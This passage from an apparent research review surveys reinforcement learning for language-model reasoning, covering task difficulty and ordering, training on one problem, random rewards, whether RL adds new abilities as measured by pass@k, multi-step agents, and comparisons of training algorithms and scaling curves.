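| All, with no selection | 64.4% |
| Always medium (3 to 5 successes in 8) | 64.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Gradually harder, up to 2 to 4 successes in 8 | 65.9% |
| One stage further, 1 to 3 successes in 8 | 64.1% |

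Always choosing medium problems worked no better than not selecting problems by difficulty, even though almost every group then provides a training signal. Moving on to slightly harder problems helped in all three runs, but going one stage further removed the gain each time. The pattern is consistent, but the differences are small. The best method beat the fixed medium one by 1.4 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test problems.

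### Does the order matter?

Many labs have tried training models on easy tasks before hard ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that this had no consistent advantage over random order on synthetic deduction problems, across several model families, when both orders used the same amount of training. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), models did better on hard problems when trained from easy to hard and better on easy problems when trained in the reverse order, but an even mixture did better overall than either.

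Sancaktar and colleagues found a different pattern with code. When they mixed difficulties evenly, the model learned mostly from the easy problems. Going from easy to hard gave fast progress on easy test problems but weak results on hard ones, while starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave the best balance. Starting with the hardest problems made results vary a lot between runs, because they depended heavily on a few early successes. One possible reason to avoid an easy start is that a model's attempts become less varied as RL goes on, so after training on easy problems it tries fewer different approaches to the hard ones. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) nevertheless found that easier problems helped more early in training and harder ones later.

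Order might matter more if the easy problems prepared the model for the hard ones. To test this, Sancaktar and colleagues had a model write 1,012 chains of three related problems. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point of a network. Models trained on these chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems than models trained on unrelated problems of the same difficulty, but the differences on outside tests were marginal.

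Dropping tasks that are too easy or hopelessly hard has a much larger effect than reordering the rest. None of these studies gives a lab a good reason to plan an elaborate order for the tasks.

### More problems or more kinds of problem

In the same study, increasing the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 made little difference to Qwen3-8B. With the same total training, adding 20,000 generated problems to the original 25,000 worked better than the larger real set on most of the coding measures. Real problems weren't running out, but more of them didn't add much that was new.

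Sancaktar and colleagues then kept the number of generated problems at 20,000 but took either all of them from one environment or 5,000 from each of four. In the single environment, the model had to write a program from examples. In the other three, it had to predict a program's output, find a program's input (both as in *Absolute Zero*), or find an input that makes a test fail. Training on the mixture gave better results on mathematics, which neither set included. On code, the model trained on the mixture was slightly less likely to succeed on one attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten.

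Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher on mathematics and on ten-attempt coding tests after training on these 20,000 mixed, generated problems than after training on the 25,000 real ones. But the two sets differ in origin, format and difficulty as well as variety, so the comparison between one environment and four is better evidence that variety itself helped.

### Training on a single problem

Training on one task can sometimes work as well as training on a thousand, which is odd if the choice of tasks matters so much. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem per run. They copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and made eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 per step.

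Training on one of these problems raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same accuracy. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the one problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

Another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, also worked well, although its reference answer is 12.8 and the right value is about 12.7. The untrained model gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so at first the grader rejected most of the correct answers. The model reached almost perfect training accuracy within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the right calculation mixed in, while its work on other problems remained readable.

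The model improved at algebra, geometry and number theory, and a single problem can't have taught it all three. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain, both here and in training on the full set, to fixing the format of the answers, although they think some problems, including the one about the sail, do more than that. They also raised MATH-500 accuracy by 27.4 points with no reward, just by encouraging more varied output. The problem still had to be solvable, though. Nearly any single problem gave a gain of around 30 points, except those on which the model could hardly ever earn a reward.

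This result is weak evidence of how many tasks a lab needs to train a model that already formats its answers well. The training used fewer problems but not less computing power, since its 1,500 steps come to about 1.5 million rollouts.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the information from the grading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each of five rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

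| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

With Qwen, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when rewards were random or given for wrong answers. Training on a single problem also often failed outside the Qwen family, although Wang and colleagues got it to work on a small Llama model. Even for Qwen, the four substitutes changed scores on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data was collected, by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

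One explanation is that the training strengthened the model's existing tendency to write code. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it couldn't run it. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its solutions contained code. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is only about 8 of the 21 points gained with random rewards. Even a complete switch to code would have added less than 12 points, so something else must have improved too.

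The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* explains why random rewards would strengthen a habit. GRPO caps each update in proportion to a token's current probability, so likely tokens can gain more. With a cap of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to 72% in one update, while a token at 5% can rise only to 6%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this effect is too weak to act as a learning signal. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and in the reasoning model QwQ. They propose instead that a strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards do it less damage.

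Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems this way on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

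That is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also got such gains on synthetic arithmetic with an OLMo model. They compared a version saved at the end of the main pretraining with one saved early in the next phase, which used more carefully chosen data. When both versions trained on the later one's rollouts with the same random scores, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9.

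The gains behind these averages vary widely from run to run. On rollouts from the earlier version, the best of 16 runs took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. This fits what Wu and colleagues saw, since a method that occasionally produces a large gain but usually does almost nothing gives no reliable improvement.

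*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and caps. Whatever the mechanism, a gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen model is poor evidence that a set of tasks is good. A lab can check by also training the same model on the same tasks with random rewards, and crediting the tasks only with the difference between the two gains.

The OLMo experiments also show a weakness in choosing tasks by pass rate, which measures how often a model can earn a reward at the start of training but not how much it will gain from earning it. Two saved versions both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. When trained with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

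### Mixing subjects

Labs train models heavily on mathematics and code because the answers are easy to check, so it matters whether that training helps with other kinds of tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that what models learn from them doesn't transfer as well as what they learn from other tasks.

Wang and colleagues' results on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, show that transfer can be unpredictable. Training on 7,500 mathematics problems raised the score from 48.0% to 51.6%. Training on 1,209 problems from another collection lowered it to 42.2%, but training on just one of those problems raised it to 55.8%. One mathematics problem contains hardly any science, so the model probably changed more in how it answers than in what it knows. The same may be true of the gains in *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), in which training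 on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on an artificial problem that combined several subjects produced larger gains.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning across six subjects. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when they trained on other subjects. To get better at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed to train on those subjects directly. If this holds for larger models, a lab can't rely on mathematics and code to improve a model at the kinds of work that pretraining covered least, which are also the kinds for which the lab has the fewest ready-made tasks.

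The effect of coding practice on mathematics depends on the model and the kind of coding. When Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 generated program-writing problems to the real ones, mathematics scores rose for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B but stayed level or fell slightly for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B improved at mathematics when trained on the four-environment mixture, compared with program-writing alone. Predicting a program's output requires step-by-step calculation, which is closer to solving a mathematics problem than writing a program is.

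## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In that case, even excellent tasks could not take the model far beyond what it learned in pretraining, and a lab that wanted new abilities would need a better pretrained model. If RL can also teach new skills, the supply of suitable tasks matters much more. Yao's point that prior knowledge was the missing ingredient fits either view, because a skill can build on earlier knowledge and still be new.

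Researchers usually test whether RL adds abilities by comparing pass@k before and after RL. The argument is that if the pretrained model solves a problem even once in 256 attempts, RL didn't teach it to solve that problem.

### When the pretrained model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better at small $k$, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems at $k = 128$ than its RL version did.

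In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

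By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a test problem on one attempt, but it could solve about 43 fewer test problems when given 256 attempts at each.

The pretrained and RL models solved similar sets of problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the RL model solved one that the pretrained model didn't, and failed on four that the pretrained model solved.

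Yue and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model to choose good lines of reasoning it already had. GRPO can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, and pretraining largely determines which ones it makes. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one raised pass@k at every $k$, presumably because the teacher supplied reasoning that the student would not have produced.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

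Imagine a test with two problems. Problem A needs algebra and problem B needs a diagram.

| | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

With eight rollouts per problem, problem A gives a training signal 94% of the time and problem B only 15%. Training therefore mostly strengthens the model's use of algebra, and the model starts using it on B as well. In 256 attempts, at least one success is almost certain at a 2% pass rate, but the chance is only 23% at a 0.1% pass rate.

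Someone who wants a single answer would still prefer the trained model. Being right once in 256 attempts is useful only if something, such as software tests or a proof checker, can pick out the right attempt.

A fall in average pass@256 can also hide new abilities. If training lets a model solve six new problems but it loses the ability to solve ten others, the average falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly cancelled out these gains.

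### Lucky guesses and narrow practice

Another objection is that a model can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. The pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems from a grade-school test, and for five of the six from the AIME, excluding one unclear case. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing probably inflates some of the mathematics scores, but it can't explain the whole result.

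A more basic problem with using pass@k to define ability is that a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve everything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit. That's reasonable, but the limit is still arbitrary. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it nine times in ten has gained something important, whether or not we call it a new ability.

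The training was also narrow. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Most of the fall in pass@256 on the test problems came after step 150. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose slightly by step 150, from 96.2% to 97.2%, before falling to 95.4%. More varied tasks might have delayed or prevented the decline.

NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the set of problems the model could solve kept growing for some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off for others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) single out ProRL's gains on puzzles made of letters in a grid, which the starting model was bad at. They also point out that such a large mixture of training tasks makes it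 hard to tell how or why the model learned a new strategy.

### Tasks the starting model never solves

For a cleaner test, Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming tasks that includes some the starting model can't do. One group is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen programs written in it. In a typical task, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

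Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test tasks in 128 attempts each. Training with all-or-nothing scores failed because every rollout scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, but progress soon stalled with complete solutions still below 1%. When they switched back to all-or-nothing scores, the model could now learn. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and by the end it could solve essentially all the test tasks.

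The partial credit only had to raise the pass rate slightly. With 768 rollouts per step, even a pass rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in about half the steps.

It's hard to describe this as making an existing ability more reliable, since the starting model had failed at least 12,800 times in a row. But the model may already have had all the necessary skills, such as keeping track of a pattern, and learned to combine them in an unfamiliar language.

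On a harder group of Manufactoria tasks, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on easier tasks could replace partial credit, but only with some kinds of task. Practice in matching patterns on the tape prepared the model for the target tasks, while practice in treating the colours as binary numbers and comparing them didn't, although it was about as difficult.

In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising features such as moving walls and gravity separately, it solved some new combinations of them 60% to 70% of the time, up from almost never before training. It still failed almost every time on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

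### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled what the model knew before RL. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_15 puts brackets around every character, and func_16 removes a character if it repeats the one before it. Order matters. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b» because the brackets separate the repeated letters.

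Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function by imitating correct worked examples. The researchers then trained it with the definitions hidden and tested it on combinations of functions that this second stage hadn't included.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of its own correct attempts at pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
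| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues think that tests of mixed difficulty can hide new skills because they contain many problems the starting model can already solve.

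The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown scored about 17% on problems with three numbers. After RL on combinations of string functions, it scored 35% without any RL on Countdown. A model that had the same RL training but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

Other experiments had less success with combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately usually couldn't solve problems that needed both. This agrees with the top row of the table, since those models hadn't practised combining the skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the table. Its models practised chains of three to five algebra problems, but RL helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two.

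Difficulty could explain the conflict. Llama could already solve some pairs when RL began, while a model that has never chained two problems together may never complete a chain of three. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. Accuracy stayed below 3% during RL on combinations of four string functions. After a supervised warm-up on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, RL increased it to about 50% with half as much training.

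### The edge of a model's ability

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested the effect of difficulty directly by controlling the pretraining as well. They pretrained small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. They then used RL to train each model on one of four ranges of difficulty, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

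RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems with two to ten operations. The models could already solve nearly all of these problems given enough attempts, so there was almost nothing new to learn. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training on tasks that were much too hard for the model didn't have this effect, because the model hardly ever earned a reward.

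The paper calls the useful range the "edge of competence", an idea that largely reconciles the other experiments. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, and found few new abilities. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs that their model could only sometimes solve, and found new skills. In DELTA, partial credit brought tasks that had been too hard into this range.

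A lab can filter tasks by pass rate to find those at the edge of a model's ability, but those tasks become too easy as the model improves, so the lab keeps needing harder ones. This supports the view that tasks are a bottleneck, although pretraining determines which tasks are at that edge when reinforcement learning begins.

Pretraining also has to cover the basics of a new setting before RL can extend a model's skills to it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data included simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, the model couldn't apply its skills in the new setting after RL. At 1%, it could, even on problems with 20 operations. It isn't clear whether the share of the data or the number of tokens matters. One per cent was 100 million tokens here, but it would be 100 billion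 for a model pretrained on 10 trillion, and few professions have written that much about their work.

Facts are an extreme case, because rewarding correct answers can't give a model a fact it never read. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made a model much more likely to answer factual questions correctly within a few attempts, but that its lead over the starting model narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256, so most of the facts were already in the starting model.

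The training just before RL also matters. Zhang and colleagues added mid-training, a phase of ordinary text prediction, on problems at the edge of the model's ability. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RL alone. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after supervised fine-tuning only sharpened what a model could do on grade-school mathematics, while RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

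### Agents that take many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might teach more in environments where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and a search tool. Some questions needed a chain of searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 and the RL model solved 81.

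The RL model gained five questions and lost one. This is weak evidence, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The comparison with an imitation model, trained on expert solutions to the same practice questions, is more convincing. The imitation model solved only 73 questions. It missed nine that the RL model solved, and solved only one that the RL model missed.

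*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from four interactive tests, including programming and database work. The RL models stayed ahead as $k$ grew, but when they had only a few turns, their lead shrank and they sometimes fell behind.

This seems to be because they had become better at recovering from mistakes. When both models faced the same situation in the programming test, the RL model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, that rose to 67.3%. The RL model then completed 38.5% of these tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. A question-and-answer task gives a model little practice at this, because the attempt ends before it sees the effects of a mistake.

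Studies of models' internals disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end, and interpreted them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a model might learn new ways to use the same representation.

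### Larger models and new mathematics

None of these experiments used a model anywhere near the size of the leading labs' best. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems joined so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training on pairs raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 58.5% to 78.4%, so the benefit of training on combined problems isn't limited to tiny models. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, which can't show whether the starting model would have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

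In 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so they can't have copied the proofs. But the labs haven't disclosed how they trained these models, so we can't tell how much of the success came from RL, how much from pretraining, and how much from generating and checking a huge number of attempts.

A model can also find a new proof without learning a new kind of reasoning. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps in a row, and a pretrained model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raised the success rate per step to 99%, it would find the proof about once in seven or eight attempts. Measured by pass@1024, the model would have a new ability, even though it could already do each step before RL.

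## How much do better algorithms gain on the same tasks?

If small gains in reliability can add up to new abilities, a lab might get those gains from a better algorithm instead of better tasks. Researchers test how much the algorithm matters by training the same model on the same tasks and changing only the algorithm.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such comparisons. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.) They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others from the same collection. After an early phase, the pass rate $R$ followed the same kind of curve as the EdgeBench scores, with computing power in place of time:

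$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used so far, $R_0$ the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the halfway point and $B$ the steepness. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

A better method can raise the performance ceiling or reach it sooner. The table gives fits for versions of ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues settled on.

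| Version of ScaleRL | Halfway point (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Longer rollouts, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 71.0% |

The version that leads in a short test can fall behind with more training. Suppose the standard version and the one with longer rollouts both start at 30%. On the fitted curves, the standard version would reach about 54% after 5,000 GPU-hours and the longer-rollout version only 36%. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the standard version would be at 61% and the longer-rollout version at 64%.

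Khatri and colleagues started from a method close to GRPO, and two changes clearly raised its ceiling. The first was to the loss function, the formula that turns scores into an update. GRPO stops learning from a token once its probability has moved past a cap, while a newer formula called CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it. The second change was to use more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the added precision shrinks that mismatch. Although this second change involves no new idea about learning, it raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

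Most of the other choices mainly affected speed, including how to average over tokens, how to normalise advantages, and whether to keep generating rollouts while the model updates. Part of the recipe is really task selection, since ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model passes it at least 90% of the time. In the first round of tests, this also raised the performance ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all stayed within about two points of each other, which is also the margin of error for repeated runs. Even the precision fix made little difference to this model once the other components were in place. The speeds differed more, with a steepness $B$ of 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for the older loss function. If both versions reached the halfway point with the same computing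 power, the older one would need about 16% more computing power than the CISPO version to make 90% of its gain.

In mathematics, a carefully built method improves steadily and predictably, which is good evidence that it is a strong learning algorithm. A standard method may not be one, since a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so its ceiling doesn't apply to RL on other tasks. The test problems also resemble the training problems, so the curve doesn't measure transfer to new environments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after most runs have ended. Its own predictions for up to twice the computing power were very reliable in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning.

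### Do elaborate recipes do better?

Many RL recipes for small models use several training stages, settings that change during training, and penalties for long answers. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops nearly all of this and uses GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, fixed settings and about 17,000 mathematics problems. On nine mathematics tests, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 37.7% to 54.9%, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which trained the same starting model in nine stages. On a second model, the simple recipe reached 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a method that gives the model partial solutions as hints.

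This comparison doesn't hold the tasks fixed, and mathematics tests don't measure what ProRL learned from its wider range of tasks. The reported twofold saving in computing power also assumes that ProRL-V2 discarded half its rollouts. Without that assumption, the two methods used about the same amount. Still, the simple recipe gained 17 points over the starting model, and ProRL-V2's additional techniques show no clear benefit in mathematics.

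Two plausible improvements to the simple recipe made it worse. The model trained with the original recipe scored about 55% on the 2024 AIME. The score levelled off at 50% when training included a penalty for very long answers, and at 45% when it also used a more lenient answer checker. In both cases, according to He, Qu and colleagues, the model's attempts became much less varied.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained small models on the same 1,800 school mathematics problems while removing parts of the GRPO algorithm.

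| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.8 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 |
| GRPO without the cap | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| GRPO, learning only from better-than-average answers | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Raw scores, with no comparison within the group | 22.6 | 30.9 |

These are average scores on five English mathematics tests. Removing the cap did no harm. Removing the comparison between attempts, which is GRPO's central idea, lowered the larger model's score by more than six points and left it worse than before training. The smaller model got worse when it learned only from its better answers. On science questions, however, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar single-attempt accuracy whether models learned only from successes, only from failures or from both. In theory, the three methods should give the same result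 if the batches are large enough, because the comparison mainly reduces noise.

Simpler loss functions can fail in asynchronous training, where the model learns from rollouts made by slightly older versions of itself. *ASymPO* (2026) tested two in this setting, and training collapsed with both on all three models, while GRPO stayed stable. GRPO's formula corrects for the difference between versions. That correction is probably unnecessary when the rollouts come from the current version, as they did for Carrino and colleagues.

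Rankings can also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods, most of which learn from stored answers instead of new rollouts, on the same school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO came first at 58.0%, and a stored-answer method called SimPO scored 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first at 85.8%, though Li didn't run GRPO at that size. On harder problems from MATH, five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within 0.54 points of each other.

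Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one point, but that figure fits the stored-answer methods much better than the versions of GRPO. Li's version of CISPO scored 5.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although CISPO was the best loss function in Khatri and colleagues' tests. The low score probably comes from the implementation or the settings, which can evidently matter far more than the choice of loss function.

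### Giving credit to single steps

Most of these experiments used mathematics problems, where the model writes one answer. GRPO's single shared advantage is a bigger handicap for an agent that takes dozens of actions before it gets a score. A method called GiGPO looks for situations that several rollouts reached, such as standing in front of the same closed fridge. It compares what followed each choice made there, and adds the result to the usual advantage:

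$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{GRPO}} + \omega A_{\text{same situation}}$$

where $\omega$ sets how much the comparison counts.

*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports these success rates on simulated household tasks and online shopping, averaged over three runs:

| Tasks and model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Household, 1.5 billion | 70.3% | 85.2% |
| Household, 7 billion | 79.8% | 89.5% |
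| Shopping, 1.5 billion | 52.2% | 62.3% |
| Shopping, 7 billion | 67.2% | 74.8% |

The gains of 8 to 15 points are much larger than the differences between good training recipes for mathematics. A third method did better still, but it is the paper's own proposal, so its results deserve more caution than the comparison between the two older methods.

The advantage doesn't appear on every task. Zhu and colleagues also tested GiGPO on FrozenLake, a small grid game, where it helped a lot when the agent had few turns. On BFCL, a test of using software functions, GiGPO and PPO did no better than GRPO. Rollouts often reach the same state on a small grid but rarely do in long sessions with software tools.

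Even when situations match, GiGPO may have too few examples to compare. Suppose only two rollouts reach the fridge. One opens it but later drops the food and fails, while the other walks away and succeeds by another route. GiGPO would penalize opening the fridge, even though the failure came from dropping the food. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this sensitivity to small or unbalanced groups as a weakness.

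Zhu and colleagues had more success changing the tasks. They varied the number of turns allowed during training, which improved results across different turn limits without requiring them to score individual steps.

### Environments that shape the algorithm

Researchers can also use environments to produce a learning algorithm. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, in which a neural network replaces the equations that people normally write for updating an agent. Many agents practise at once, each in its own environment, and all use this network to learn from their experience. The system then adjusts the network so that the agents learn better.

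Oh and colleagues discovered a learning rule using 57 Atari games and found that it also worked on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the discovery process to produce a second rule, and tested both rules on three games that had not been used to discover either. The discovered rule improved as the environments used to discover it became more numerous, varied and complex.

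So a lab that builds more varied environments might also get a better algorithm from them. If Sutton is right that the field needs fundamentally new algorithms, this is one way to look for them. But DiscoRL's environments were all games, and it isn't clear that the same approach would improve on GRPO for language models. Cheap substitutes for the games may not be good enough. *GREMLIN* (2026) replaced them with 16 randomly generated neural environments, and did not establish whether longer training would yield a competitive rule.

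The environment also affects how an algorithm responds to more computing power. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues studied A2C, an algorithm from 2016, in two video games. They used small runs to choose the settings and model size for runs with 100 times as much computing power. In Craftax, a survival game with dungeons, the large run scored 54.0%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. The old algorithm reached this score with 135 billion frames of play, about 34 times as many as the previous best used.

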